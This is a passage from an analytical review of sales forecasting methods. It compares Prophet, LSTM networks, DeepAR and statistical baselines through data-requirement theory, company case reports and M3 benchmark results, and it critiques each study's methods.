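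With less history than the limit, the seasonal estimates have infinite margins of error, according to Foresight (2007), the journal that published the article. Estimates can still be poor with more history than that, and Hyndman and Kostenko note that published tables of sample sizes oversimplify. *Know your time series* warns that when the record is too short, a forecaster is much more likely to find seasonality that does not exist than to miss seasonality that does.

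Other thresholds are only rules of thumb. Hyndman finds no justification for the 30 observations that textbooks often require before fitting an ARIMA model. He ran an automatic ARIMA procedure on 144 series with fewer than 20 observations each, selecting models with a standard criterion that weighs fit against the number of parameters. The data supported only very simple models, with one parameter or none for 127 of the series and never more than three.

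Montero-Manso and Hyndman give both a minimum and a practical figure for the data needed by a linear model that uses the last 40 values of one series. The algebraic minimum is 80 observations, because the first 40 serve only as inputs and the other 40 are just enough to solve for 40 coefficients. In practice, they say, such a model needs 10 to 100 times as many observations as parameters, which would be 400 to 4,000, or at least 33 years of monthly sales. This multiplier is a rule of thumb for ordinary least squares. It is a poor guide for a regularized network, because it would require more than a century of daily sales for an LSTM with 4,352 weights.

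Learning theory offers a more general formula, which Montero-Manso and Hyndman use:

error on new data < error on past data + √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

M is the number of different functions that fitting could produce, N is the effective number of observations, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Errors run from 0 to 1. More flexible models have a larger M, so their error on new data can be further above their error on past data, and more observations narrow this possible gap. The formula covers the worst case, so it is too cautious to tell a company how many months to collect and is more useful for comparing methods. For example, a computer can store about 2⁶⁴ different values of a single parameter, so a one-parameter model has an M of about 2⁶⁴. With 36 observations and a δ of 5%, the possible gap is 0.82.

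In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) tested how much history flexible methods need before they become worth using. They suspected that Makridakis and colleagues had found machine learning inaccurate because the series in that earlier study averaged only 118 months. They took 90 longer series from several fields, cut each to 1,000 observations, and compared five statistical methods with five machine learning methods. They trained every method on the first 18 observations and forecast the next one, then added one observation at a time until they reached the end of each series.

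Statistical methods ranked higher than machine learning methods on short histories, but lower as the histories grew. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, which planners often need, machine learning methods only matched the statistical ones as the histories grew, and ARIMA had the best average rank of all ten methods.

Cerqueira and colleagues marked 144 observations on their charts because that was the length of the longest series in the earlier test, and they found statistical methods ahead up to that point. People sometimes read this as a threshold, but the study tested no neural networks, so 144 is not an estimate of how much history an LSTM needs. The number also does not carry over between types of data, since 144 observations cover 12 years of monthly sales but less than five months of daily sales, which is too short to include a full yearly cycle.

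### One network for many products

Forecasters have long used data from other products when a product has too little history of its own. *Know your time series* describes how a company replacing a product with a slightly changed version can start from the old version's trend and seasonality, or use estimates for the whole category. A global model goes further and estimates everything from all the products at once.

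*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes a global LSTM network developed at Amazon. At each step, the network takes in the previous sales figure, the product's age, calendar inputs such as the week of the year, and a label, which can be the product's category. It outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for the next value, rather than a single forecast. For unit sales, this is a negative binomial distribution, which covers whole numbers from zero up and has mean μ and variance μ + αμ². Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed sales as probable as possible.

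To forecast several weeks, DeepAR draws a random value from the distribution for the first week, feeds it back in as if it were that week's actual sales, and repeats this for each later week. The result is one possible future, and Salinas and colleagues drew 200 of them for each product. A planner who wants a 90% chance of having enough stock for four weeks can add up the four weeks' demand in each simulated future and stock the amount that 90% of the totals do not exceed.

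A single network needs some adjustments to handle both products that sell one unit a week and products that sell thousands. DeepAR divides each product's sales by one plus their average, then scales the output back up. It also trains more often on examples from high-volume products, because these products are few and errors on them are costly. Some training windows start before a product existed, with zeros for the missing weeks, so the network also learns how new products behave and can forecast an item with little or no history of its own.

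In one test, Salinas and colleagues trained DeepAR on 42 months of sales for 1,046 car parts, about as much history as a company with three years of records would have. The network read only eight months at a time, too few to include the same month last year, so it could learn a yearly pattern only from the month number among its inputs. It had three layers of 40 units, or about 33,000 weights by the formula above. A single part would have provided only 42 sales figures to train those weights, but the parts together provided about 44,000, which the researchers turned into 35,000 training examples. For Amazon's own products, DeepAR had fewer weights (roughly 300,000) than there were items (534,884).

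Salinas and colleagues conclude that the method also works on collections of only a few hundred series. Their smallest collection had 370 series, one per electricity customer, each with about 5,800 hourly readings, for a total of more than two million. A company with 370 products and three years of monthly sales has only about 13,000 sales figures, so applying their conclusion to that company is an extrapolation.

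### Why 30,000 products help more than four

Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that products do not strictly need to be similar for pooling to work. Any method that forecasts each series from its own past must give the same forecast for two series with identical pasts, so a single function from pasts to forecasts can reproduce all the forecasts of the separate models. The proof requires the function to use the whole record. If it reads only the last 12 months, two products that match over that year but differed before will get the same forecast, even if separate models would have forecast them differently. Global models therefore tend to need longer windows. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a function.

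The comparison of data needs uses the formula for the gap between past and new errors. Whether a business fits a separate model to each of K products or one global model to all of them, it has K times as many observations as it would for one product. The total complexity of the separate models also grows with K because each product has its own parameters, while the global model stays the same size. The formula gives both approaches the same worst-case guarantee if they fit past sales equally well and the global model has as many parameters as all the separate models together.

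This explains much of the difference between a small company and a large one. Suppose the alternative is seasonal exponential smoothing with 16 parameters per product. Four products then allow a global model with 64 parameters, enough for an LSTM with three units, while 30,000 products allow 480,000 parameters, enough for 345 units. The LSTM with 32 units has about as many parameters as separate smoothing models for 270 products. The calculation ignores regularization and compares only worst cases, so 270 is not a strict minimum, but it shows how strongly the suitable model size depends on the number of products.

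The formula also assumes that the series are independent, but series for products that share customers and promotions depend on each other. Montero-Manso and Hyndman warn that the guarantee no longer holds when this dependence is strong.

Their experiments mostly support the theory. On the 617 monthly series, one linear formula with 25 coefficients forecast more accurately than separate ARIMA models with about 1,600 parameters in total. The separate models had fitted the past better, so their problem was overfitting. Pooled linear models also beat separate ones on almost all the other collections. The exceptions were 72 series that were partly artificial and 107 economic indicators, where pooling still beat two of the three standard methods. Pooling can work on small collections too. It won on COVID-19 deaths in 56 regions, with fewer than 80 days of training data for each, but those series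 all measured the same thing, and the winning model was far simpler than an LSTM.

Pooling can be a disadvantage for a company that cares mainly about one product. Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that for a single series, a local model has the better worst-case guarantee if both approaches choose from the same set of functions. The global model reduces the average error across all products, so the best compromise for four of them may not be the best forecast for the one that earns most of the revenue.

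A company with few products can add series from other sources to its training pool. The proof about global models holds even if the added series are unrelated to the company's sales. Pretrained forecasters apply the same idea to very large collections of other organizations' data.

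## Case reports in which both models were tried

Pillai and Nazir worked with a mattress brand that sells online in the United States and outsources its manufacturing. The manufacturers serve several brands, so they need to know months ahead how much capacity and foam each brand will want. Pillai and Nazir had daily orders from April 2018 to July 2024, about 2,300 days, for mattresses 10, 12, 14 and 16 inches thick. They forecast each thickness separately and added the daily forecasts into monthly totals.

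### The brand's version of Prophet

Pillai and Nazir gave Prophet 16 inputs in addition to its trend, seasons and holidays. Eight describe recent sales, such as orders one day and 60 days earlier and average orders over the last 30 days. Six mark the quarter, weekends and selling seasons such as Black Friday, and two are seven-day averages of COVID-19 cases and deaths. They reasoned that more deaths led to stricter lockdowns, which kept people at home and made them more likely to buy things for their homes. They report that adding the death counts lowered the MAPE by 27.3% on average between March and June 2020.

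When forecasting a day three months ahead, the system cannot use the previous day's orders as an input because they aren't known yet. Instead, it sets each recent-sales input to the average of its last three known values and keeps that number for the whole forecast. This lets Prophet react to recent sales, which the standard model cannot do, but a promotion during the last three known days could raise the forecast for the entire quarter.

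The inputs also make the model harder to interpret. Average orders over the last 30 days rise when the business grows, so the fitting procedure can attribute growth to either that input or the trend. A planner who looks only at the trend line may then underestimate the growth.

Pillai and Nazir tuned six settings separately for each mattress, choosing the combination with the lowest MAPE on past dates. These were the resulting errors, with the error under standard settings for comparison:

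| Mattress | MAPE, 1 month ahead | 2 months | 3 months | 3 months, standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch | 8.3% | 10.6% | 13.5% | 17.6% |
| 12-inch | 7.4% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| 14-inch | 9.6% | 12.3% | 19.9% | 23.8% |
| 16-inch | 10.3% | 12.7% | 15.2% | 16.4% |

For the 10-inch mattress, the search selected 55 changepoints over the first 97% of the record, compared with Prophet's default of 25 over the first 80%. In a record of 2,300 days, the trend can change slope as late as 70 days before the end, which leaves little data for estimating the last slope. Four of this product's settings were at the highest value the search allowed.

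Tuning lowered the three-month error by 1.2 to 4.1 percentage points, but Pillai and Nazir do not give the test dates. If they measured the errors on the dates they used to choose the settings, part of the improvement is luck, because a search through many combinations of settings will find some that happen to suit those months.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The printed improvement for the 16-inch mattress is 4.9%, but a fall from 16.4% to 15.2% is a relative improvement of 7.3%. For the 12-inch mattress, the setting that controls how easily the trend bends is 0.12 in the code and 0.01 in the text. Prophet's default of 0.05 lies between the two, so a reader cannot tell whether the trend was more or less flexible than usual.

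### The network the brand rejected

Pillai and Nazir describe their LSTMs in one paragraph. The networks had one to three layers of 32 to 128 units and read windows of 30 to 90 days. With one input, such networks have between about 4,400 and 330,000 weights. On the 12-inch mattress, the LSTMs came "within 1-2%" of Prophet's MAPE. Training took roughly eight to ten times as long and needed substantially more data. The forecasts did not separate trend, seasonality and outside effects, which Pillai and Nazir say made them difficult for the people involved to understand and trust.

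There is no table of LSTM results, so the "1-2%" accuracy claim can be read in several ways. It may refer to the three-month forecast, where Prophet's MAPE was 10.8%. In that case, if "1-2%" means percentage points and the LSTM was the worse model, the LSTM's MAPE was between 11.8% and 12.8%. If it means a share of Prophet's error, the two models were at most about 0.2 points apart. The LSTM may even have been more accurate. Under all of these readings, the LSTM, which the brand turned down, had a lower error than Prophet with standard settings (14.5%).

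Pillai and Nazir also do not say whether the LSTM received the calendar and COVID inputs that they gave Prophet, and its windows were too short to include the same month of the previous year. If its only input was recent orders, a near tie with a model that had 16 extra inputs would be a good result for the LSTM. They give no LSTM results for the other three mattresses.

The complaint about a lack of data does not fit this brand well, because it had more than six years of daily orders. With that history, the LSTM nearly matched Prophet on the 12-inch mattress. A lack of data may have been an obstacle for the 16-inch mattress, which was the newest. Pillai and Nazir did not shorten the history to find out how little data would make the LSTM fall behind.

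Their evidence on trust consists of discussions with people in the industry. They do not say how many people saw the LSTM's forecasts, and they report neither a survey nor any record of planners overriding a forecast. Their sentence on training time does not include a measured time or the hardware used, and it cites the 1997 paper that introduced the LSTM, 20 years before Prophet existed. They also cite a 2019 paper for a claim about how volatile sales became during the pandemic.

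The brand also turned down a forecast that was more accurate than Prophet's. Pillai and Nazir averaged Prophet, ARIMA and ETS, giving more weight to the models that had recently been more accurate, and this lowered the MAPE by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points. They rejected the ensemble because it took three to four times as much computing and meant maintaining several models. An LSTM that was only about as accurate as Prophet therefore had little chance of being adopted, even if planners had trusted it.

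Pillai and Nazir report that the new system reduced rush orders by 42%, but they compare it with the brand's earlier practice of planning one month ahead. An equally accurate LSTM might have achieved the same reduction.

### Two companies with short records

In *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning LSTM and Prophet Models*, Suhardiansyah and Sitorus (2025) trained both models on only 61 days of sales from a supermarket in North Sumatra, Indonesia, and forecast the next 30. Prophet's average error was 1.34 million rupiah a day, about a third less than the LSTM's 1.99 million.

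The LSTM took seven days of data as input, which left 54 training examples. It also forecast recursively, so from the eighth forecast day on, its inputs were all its own forecasts. Prophet only had to estimate a trend and a weekly pattern that had repeated almost nine times.

The test is still weak evidence, even for that supermarket. Ramadan took up nearly all of March 2025 and Eid al-Fitr followed at the end of the month, so the models were trained on two months that were unusual for an Indonesian shop and tested on a more typical one. Neither model had holiday inputs. Suhardiansyah and Sitorus also did not include a simple forecast, such as repeating the last week of April, which may have been more accurate than both models.

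Prophet did badly at a small Swiss company with 44 months of sales and a peak every November. In *Improving Sales Forecasting by Combining Key Account Managers’ Inputs and Models*, Ramosaj, Ramosaj and Widmer (2022) trained the models on the first 32 months and tested them on the last 12. The company sold 16,718 units in the test year. SARIMA, which is ARIMA with seasonal terms, forecast 3.3% too few. Prophet forecast 43.7% too many, which would have left about 7,300 units unsold if the company had produced that number. The managers responsible for the company's markets forecast 17.8% too many.

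Ramosaj and colleagues do not explain why Prophet missed by so much. Prophet may have extended a period of growth in a straight line for a whole year. They chose each model's settings by its error on the same 12 months they used for the comparison, so Prophet performed this badly even with settings picked in hindsight. They give no results for an LSTM alone.

### When recent values matter more than the calendar

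The LSTM was clearly more accurate than Prophet at an Italian food wholesaler. In *Comparing Prophet and Deep Learning to ARIMA in Forecasting Wholesale Food Prices*, Menculini, Marini and colleagues (2021) forecast the average price of three products one week ahead, from January 2019 until the first Italian lockdown in March 2020.

| Product | MAPE, ARIMA | MAPE, Prophet | MAPE, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
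| Rice | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Gorgonzola | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Cured ham | 2.2% | 4.2% | 2.2% |

The price of ham next week depends mostly on its price this week. ARIMA and the LSTM both predicted the change from the current price, whereas Prophet's fitted curve does not start from that price. Refitting Prophet every week with the latest price did not make up for this, even though the networks' weights stayed the same throughout the test.

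The ham network is also relevant to data needs, because it matched ARIMA despite breaking the rule that a model needs more observations than parameters. It had 96 units and nine inputs, or about 40,700 weights, and Menculini and colleagues trained it on some 260 weeks of data. They used dropout and chose the number of training passes by early stopping. The network's inputs included the number of customers and the cost of the product, which ARIMA did not have, but they conclude that these extra inputs were not very informative.

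The comparison left out the naive forecast, which simply repeats last week's price, so ARIMA and the LSTM may have learned little beyond the fact that prices change slowly. The models also forecast prices, not sales.

The latest figures are also informative for hourly sales. Ecevit, Öztürk and colleagues (2023) found the LSTM more accurate than Prophet and SARIMA for an online shop's hourly sales (*Short-Term Sales Forecasting Using LSTM and Prophet Based Models in E-Commerce*).

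Prophet's ranking can also change from one dataset to another when no LSTM is involved. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* reports that Prophet's error was about 50% higher than ARIMA's on financial data. On retail data with strong seasonal and calendar patterns, Prophet beat both SARIMA and a machine learning method. The researchers used the same experimental design for both datasets, so the difference came from the data.

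### A delivery company that already used Prophet

The delivery platform Stuart was using Prophet to plan its couriers when Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2024) tested alternatives in *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms*. They had hourly parcel numbers for 294 areas of the United Kingdom from January 2019 to March 2021. Each method forecast the next seven days every night, and the researchers compared the next-day forecasts.

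They measured errors with a version of sMAPE and with the company's own costs. Each parcel above the forecast cost 1.14, because no courier might be available, and each parcel below it cost 0.54, because a courier might be paid to wait. The table shows some of the results, scaled so that the researchers' own method is 100. The first period runs from February 2019 to March 2020 and the second from April 2020 to March 2021.

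| Method | sMAPE, first period | sMAPE, second period | Cost, first period | Cost, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour last week | 125 | 120 | 130 | 127 |
| ETS | 107 | 102 | 112 | 109 |
| Prophet | 104 | 116 | 121 | 131 |
| LSTM | 111 | 121 | 116 | 124 |
| LSTM with break detection | 107 | 106 | 107 | 102 |

Prophet had a lower sMAPE than the plain LSTM in both periods, but the LSTM's errors cost less in both. One reason may be how sMAPE treats zeros, since often no parcels arrived on quiet mornings before the pandemic. The cost measure depends mainly on busy hours and areas. It also penalizes low forecasts more than high ones, and Prophet's forecasts may have been too low while demand was growing. Extrapolating from the first quarter of 2021, Hu and colleagues estimate that Prophet's errors cost the company about £3.1 million a year more than those of their own method, and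 that the plain LSTM's cost £1.6 million more.

Break detection made the LSTM much better in the second period. The procedure monitors each day's forecast errors for a sudden shift. When it finds one, it trains a second copy of the model only on data from after the shift and averages the two forecasts. This lowered the LSTM's extra cost to about £18,000 a year. Adding the procedure to ETS and SARIMA improved both of them too.

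Hu and colleagues could have tuned the LSTM more thoroughly. They gave each area its own small network of ten units and retrained it once a month, because daily tuning would have taken too much computing. They chose the settings by testing on a few areas. They also tried three versions of Prophet, which differed in how easily the trend could change, and the default was the most competitive.

They repeated the test on New York's Citi Bike scheme, forecasting hourly bicycle demand in 16 areas one day ahead. Here the LSTM was much more accurate than Prophet, though the naive forecast was more accurate than either. The LSTM's sMAPE was 8% higher than that of their own method before the pandemic and 11% higher afterwards, while Prophet's was 47% and 78% higher.

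### One network for thousands of shops

The networks at Stuart were local models, and those at the mattress brand seem to have been too, since Pillai and Nazir list sharing information between products as future work. In *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*, Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020) tested a global model, DeepAR, at the South Korean internet company NAVER, using nearly five years of daily sales from 6,032 online shops. They forecast seven days ahead and repeated the test for ten separate weeks.

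DeepAR beat Prophet on every measure. Its average percentage error was 28.4%, compared with 41.5% for Prophet, and it was better at estimating the likely range of sales. Jung and colleagues built DeepAR with gated recurrent units, a simpler variant of LSTM cells, because these did slightly better. They tried 72 combinations of settings for each model, so uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

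An average of the past few days' sales had an error of 34.8%, well below Prophet's, and a basic neural network that takes past sales as inputs but has no memory beat DeepAR with an error of 26.7%. Jung and colleagues attribute Prophet's result to its neglect of the latest sales and to these shops' irregular weekly patterns. They did not give Prophet any holiday dates because they could not identify all the events that affected so many shops. They also left out shops that had a day without sales after the start of 2019, so the ranking may not hold for a company with slow-selling products.

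In a company this large, "an LSTM" can refer to several different models. *Sales Demand Forecast in E-commerce*, a study of products sold on Walmart.com, compares four of them:

- a single network for all products
- a separate network for each product group
- a single network that receives the product group as an input
- separate networks for groups of products whose sales behave alike

*Sales Demand Forecast in E-commerce using a Long Short-Term Memory Neural Network* (2019) also includes Prophet and two naive forecasts as benchmarks. Walmart.com was using some of these methods at the time.

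### Combining the two

A hybrid keeps Prophet's trend, seasons and holidays and uses an LSTM only for what they miss. Zheng (2026), in *A Hybrid LSTM-Prophet Model for Sales Forecasting and Inventory Optimization in E-Commerce*, fits Prophet first and then trains an LSTM on the residuals, the differences between actual sales and Prophet's curve. The final forecast is:

forecast = Prophet's forecast + λ × the LSTM's forecast of the residual

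The weight λ determines how much the network can change the result. In principle, the network's correction adds the response to recent sales that Prophet lacks. A planner can still look up the December effect. The correction appears as one additional number, so she can see its size but not the reason for it.

Zheng reports that a hybrid of an LSTM and Prophet was more accurate than either model alone, but the figures contradict each other and cannot support a choice between the models. In the abstract, the average absolute error is 8.7 for the hybrid, 10.5 for the LSTM and 12.3 for Prophet. In the conclusion, 12.3 is the hybrid's error. In one table, Prophet is far more accurate than the LSTM on all seven series, with a MAPE of 8.6% against 19.1% on the total. In another, the hybrid's average absolute error on the same total is more than 14 million.

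Ramosaj and colleagues combined an LSTM with SARIMA instead, which lowered their main error measure only slightly, from 109.7 to 108.2. It fell to 98.1 when the network also received the account managers' forecasts and could learn from their past mistakes. The managers spoke to retailers and saw incoming orders, so this larger improvement may have come from their knowledge rather than the type of network. It could also be chance, since there was only one test year.

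### Differences between the tests

The following tables compare the tests, leaving out those by Zheng and Ecevit and colleagues. The first covers the data.

| Business | Series | History for training | Horizon | Test dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress brand | 4 products | Daily, up to 6 years | 1 to 3 months | Not stated |
| Supermarket | Total sales | Daily, 61 days | 30 days | May 2025 |
| Swiss company | Total sales and product categories | Monthly, 32 months | 12 months | September 2020 to August 2021 |
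| Food wholesaler | 3 prices | Weekly, about 5 years | 1 week | January 2019 to March 2020 |
| Parcel delivery | 294 areas | Hourly, growing from 1 month to 2 years | 1 day | February 2019 to March 2021 |
| Bicycle hire | 16 areas | Hourly, growing from 1 month to 4 years | 1 day | February 2019 to May 2023 |
| Online shops | 6,032 shops | Daily, more than 4 years | 7 days | Ten separate weeks |

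The second covers tuning, simpler methods and results.

| Business | Network settings tried | Prophet settings tried | Simpler methods with results | More accurate of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress brand | Several sizes, number not stated | Search over 6 settings per product | None for single methods | Unclear |
| Supermarket | 1 | 1 | None | Prophet |
| Swiss company | Not stated | Search, size not stated | Exponential smoothing, SARIMA | No result for LSTM alone |
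| Food wholesaler | 54 | 25 | ARIMA | LSTM |
| Parcel delivery | A few, on some areas | 3 | Naive, ETS, SARIMA | Prophet on sMAPE, LSTM on cost |
| Bicycle hire | Not stated | Not stated | Naive, ETS, SARIMA | LSTM |
| Online shops | 72 | 72 | Moving average, linear regression, SARIMA | DeepAR |

The reports that reached different results also used different forecast horizons. Prophet won outright only once, on a 30-day forecast from a very short record, and the recurrent networks did best on forecasts of a day to a week. The mattress manufacturers needed a 90-day forecast. The LSTM comparison at the mattress brand may have covered three months, but no other report with usable LSTM results tested that horizon.

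A long horizon also leaves few independent tests, since a year of test data contains only four separate three-month periods. If a model's error in one of those periods were six percentage points higher, its average error across the four would rise by 1.5 points. That is about as large as the gap between Prophet and the LSTM at the mattress brand, even if "1-2%" means percentage points.

Many series from one company provide less evidence than the same number of independent series, because one event can affect them all. Stuart's 294 areas all went into lockdown together, and Hu and colleagues detected 181 breaks in demand within two days in March 2020. Testing on different dates helps more. At NAVER, Prophet's main error measure averaged 82 over the ten weeks but varied by about 18 between weeks, while its average gap to DeepAR was less than six. Bad weeks probably hurt every model, which would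 have made the ranking steadier than the errors themselves, but a study of a single week could have found a different model most accurate.

Uneven tuning can also determine which model has the lower error when the two are close. At the mattress brand, tuning alone changed Prophet's three-month error on the 12-inch mattress by 3.7 points, more than any plausible difference between Prophet and the LSTM. At the food wholesaler, Menculini and colleagues tried twice as many settings for the LSTM as for Prophet and trained each network ten times, keeping the best result on the validation data. The LSTM's extra tuning probably does not explain why Prophet's error on ham was almost double the LSTM's, but it could explain a difference of a few tenths of a point.

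The missing baselines matter even more because a simpler method often did as well as either model. ARIMA matched the LSTM on food prices, and ETS beat both the plain LSTM and Prophet at Stuart after the pandemic began. At the mattress brand, Pillai and Nazir say that they evaluated ARIMA and exponential smoothing and that Prophet was superior, but they report no forecast errors for those methods and cite the paper that introduced Prophet. A simpler model may have been enough for the brand.

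Published reports are also a selective sample. Hu and colleagues, Ramosaj and colleagues and Zheng each propose their own method and find it the best or nearly the best. Companies have little reason to write a paper about an LSTM they dropped after a month, and they have a reason not to publish if an LSTM gives them an advantage. Jung and colleagues are an exception. They published mainly negative results after finding that well-known forecasting models often worked poorly on data other than those in the original papers.

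## Accuracy on thousands of series

A test at one company may cover only four products and a single year, so one model may look better by luck. Researchers reduce this risk by running many methods on a large public collection of series. One long-standing collection is M3, from a forecasting competition that Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000. It contains 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 other series, mostly from business and economics.

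Makridakis and colleagues report that an automated neural network in the original competition had an average sMAPE of 14.1%, compared with 15.5% for a naive benchmark and 13.0% for Theta. Theta forecasts the long-term and short-term parts of a seasonally adjusted series and combines them. A later competition compared 22 neural networks and related methods with statistical ones on monthly M3 series, and none of the 22 beat Theta.

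### A separate LSTM for each series

In 2018, Makridakis and colleagues included an LSTM in their test on 1,045 monthly M3 series. They held back the last 18 months of each series and used every method to forecast those months one month ahead. The series had 81 to 126 months of history, at least twice as much as a company with three years of records has. Naive 2 in the table is a seasonally adjusted random walk. It removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and then puts the pattern back.

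| Method | sMAPE, next month | MASE, next month | Misfit to past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 7.19% | 0.47 | 2.28% |
| Theta | 7.31% | 0.48 | 2.34% |
| ARIMA | 7.34% | 0.47 | 2.53% |
| Most accurate neural network | 8.17% | 0.53 | 2.11% |
| Naive 2 | 8.59% | 0.56 | 3.63% |
| Simple recurrent network | 9.48% | 0.54 | 1.98% |
| LSTM | 11.67% | 0.72 | 1.84% |

The last column gives the average squared error on the training data as a percentage of the series' squared average. Its square root gives a typical error on past values of about 13.6% of a series' average level for the LSTM and about 15.1% for ETS. But on new months, the LSTM's sMAPE was 62% higher than that of ETS and the highest of all 18 methods.

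Makridakis and colleagues see overfitting as a likely cause, because the networks had no safeguard comparable to the criterion that limits the number of parameters in automatic ARIMA models.

But overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, and this LSTM probably had other problems of its own. Three other machine learning methods fitted the past data even more closely than the LSTM and still forecast better, with sMAPEs between 9.5% and 10.3%. The simple recurrent network had the same number of units as the LSTM and fitted the past data almost as well, yet its MASE was slightly better than that of Naive 2.

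Several features of the test may explain the LSTM's result. The network had only six units, read three months at a time, and used a linear function where an LSTM normally uses tanh. Makridakis and colleagues used the same settings for every series, because a separate search for each would have taken too much computing. Each network was trained on one series, so it could not learn from the other 1,044.

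Makridakis and colleagues tried ten ways of preparing the data on a simple network and chose the one with the best MASE on the held-back months, which was to remove both the seasonal pattern and the trend. Using those months to choose gave the networks a small advantage from hindsight. However, leaving the trend in would have lowered the simple network's sMAPE from 8.39% to 7.96%, so the LSTM's 11.67% may slightly overstate its error. An adjustment of that size would not bring it close to ETS.

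The 2018 test also did not cover LSTMs at the horizons that factories need, because Makridakis and colleagues took only the two most accurate networks forward to the 18-month forecasts, and neither was recurrent. Those networks had average sMAPEs of 12.1% and 12.3%, compared with 11.3% for ETS and 10.9% for Theta.

*Generalized Performance of LSTM in Time-Series Forecasting* (Prater, Hanne and Dornberger, 2024) also trained a separate LSTM for each series, but on a more varied collection. It used Libra, a benchmark of 400 series from economics, finance, human activity and nature. Libra comes with results for ten other methods, including ETS, seasonal ARIMA and several machine learning methods. Each method used the first 80% of a series to forecast the rest. The LSTM had an average MASE of 2.26, the worst of all and about twice the median of 1.12. Its sMAPE was 41.3%, against a median of 25.7%.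 The LSTM tended to predict values close to a series' average and missed the seasonal pattern.

Prater and colleagues had limited hardware and kept the networks small, with 16 units in the part that processes the history and 8 in the part that produces the forecast. They made only 16 passes through the training examples and did not remove trend or seasonality first. In a side experiment on ten very short economic series, widening the LSTM's input window from 10% to 60% of the history lowered its MASE from 1.00 to 0.84. Window length again made a large difference, and a company that tries an LSTM with standard settings could easily get it wrong.

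### One network for all the series

Commentators objected that the 2018 test had missed recent advances in neural networks. Makridakis and colleagues addressed most of the objections in their 2022 follow-up. They used DeepAR, the global recurrent network from Amazon, and three other global networks: a feed-forward network without memory, a Transformer, and WaveNet, which was first designed to generate sound. For DeepAR, they tried settings from one to nine layers and 2 to 512 cells per layer, and chose those that best forecast the last part of the training data. They then trained 50 copies of each network from different random starting weights and took the median of the 50 forecasts.

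The table gives sMAPEs for the same 1,045 monthly series, now with forecasts up to 18 months ahead.

| Method | Month 1 | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | All 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 8.24% | 9.09% | 10.68% | 13.72% | 11.17% |
| ARIMA | 8.02% | 9.55% | 11.03% | 15.36% | 11.98% |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 7.91% | 8.93% | 10.31% | 13.66% | 10.97% |
| DeepAR (50 networks) | 8.05% | 9.23% | 10.91% | 13.60% | 11.25% |
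| All four types (200 networks) | 8.55% | 8.83% | 9.90% | 12.50% | 10.41% |

DeepAR was about as accurate as ETS on these series. Pooling, tuning and averaging had closed the large accuracy gap seen with the 2018 LSTM, although the 11.67% and 11.25% figures are not directly comparable because the forecast horizons differ. The ensemble of 200 networks was more accurate than either DeepAR or ETS, with an average error 5.1% lower than the ETS and ARIMA average.

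That overall advantage came from the later months. One month ahead, the 200 networks had an error 8.1% higher than the average of ETS and ARIMA. They overtook it in month four and were 8.4% more accurate by month 18. Makridakis and colleagues suggest this is because software for ETS and ARIMA picks the parameters that best predict the next value, while the networks learn to forecast the whole horizon and lose some accuracy in the early months. To check this, they tuned an exponential smoothing model with a trend once for the next month and once for all 18 months. The first version was more accurate at short horizons and the second at long ones.

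The explanation does not fit DeepAR very well. As Salinas and colleagues designed it, DeepAR learns to predict the next value, then feeds its own forecasts back in to predict later ones. Its error one month ahead was 8.05%, lower than that of ETS. The feed-forward network and WaveNet had errors above 10%, so they caused most of the ensemble's poor accuracy at the start. A company that needed forecasts for the next month would have done better with the recurrent networks alone.

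On the full M3 collection, DeepAR was more accurate than ETS for every type of data. "EXP" in the table is a statistical method that combines smoothing with a variant of Theta.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All 3,003 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 17.00% | 9.68% | 14.14% | 4.37% | 13.34% |
| Theta | 16.97% | 8.96% | 13.89% | 4.41% | 13.05% |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 16.49% | 9.50% | 13.83% | 4.37% | 13.04% |
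| EXP | 16.39% | 8.98% | 13.43% | 5.46% | 12.71% |
| DeepAR (50 networks) | 15.42% | 9.00% | 13.64% | 4.13% | 12.71% |
| All four types (200 networks) | 15.29% | 8.79% | 13.07% | 4.32% | 12.27% |

DeepAR's error was lower than ETS's by 9% on yearly series, 7% on quarterly series and 3.5% on monthly series. The advantage was smallest on monthly series, and sales planners mostly use monthly or more frequent data. When Makridakis and colleagues related each series' error to its characteristics, they found that the 200 networks handled noise and trends better, while the average of ETS and ARIMA handled seasonality better, though the differences were small. A company with a strong Christmas peak can therefore expect less from the networks than their overall results suggest.

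DeepAR was level with ETS on the 1,045 longest monthly series but ahead across all 1,428, so its advantage must have come from the 383 shorter ones. If its accuracy on the long series was the same in both tests, its average error on the shorter series was about 20.2%, compared with 22.2% for ETS. The gap would be smaller if DeepAR forecast the long series a little better once it could learn from the rest of M3, which it may have done. Even so, the result is evidence against the belief that a recurrent network needs long histories. A network that learns from many series seems to help most where a single series contains little information. The shorter series still had at least 48 months of history, so the comparison does not extend to a company with 36.

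Makridakis and colleagues repeated the test on the full collection from an earlier starting date and averaged the two rounds. The average error was 14.0% for ETS and 13.0% for DeepAR, so DeepAR's lead did not depend on one set of test months.

Sharing data across series was not enough on its own to make forecasts accurate. Makridakis and colleagues fitted a single linear formula to each type of series. Across all 3,003 series, these formulas had an sMAPE of 17.0%, worse than the 15.5% of Naive 2. Montero-Manso and Hyndman, however, had found pooled linear models more accurate than separate ones on almost all of their collections of series. Makridakis and colleagues blame the formulas' simple assumptions, since each formula had to fit series with quite different seasonal patterns. The approach did comparatively well on the yearly data, which have no seasonal patterns.

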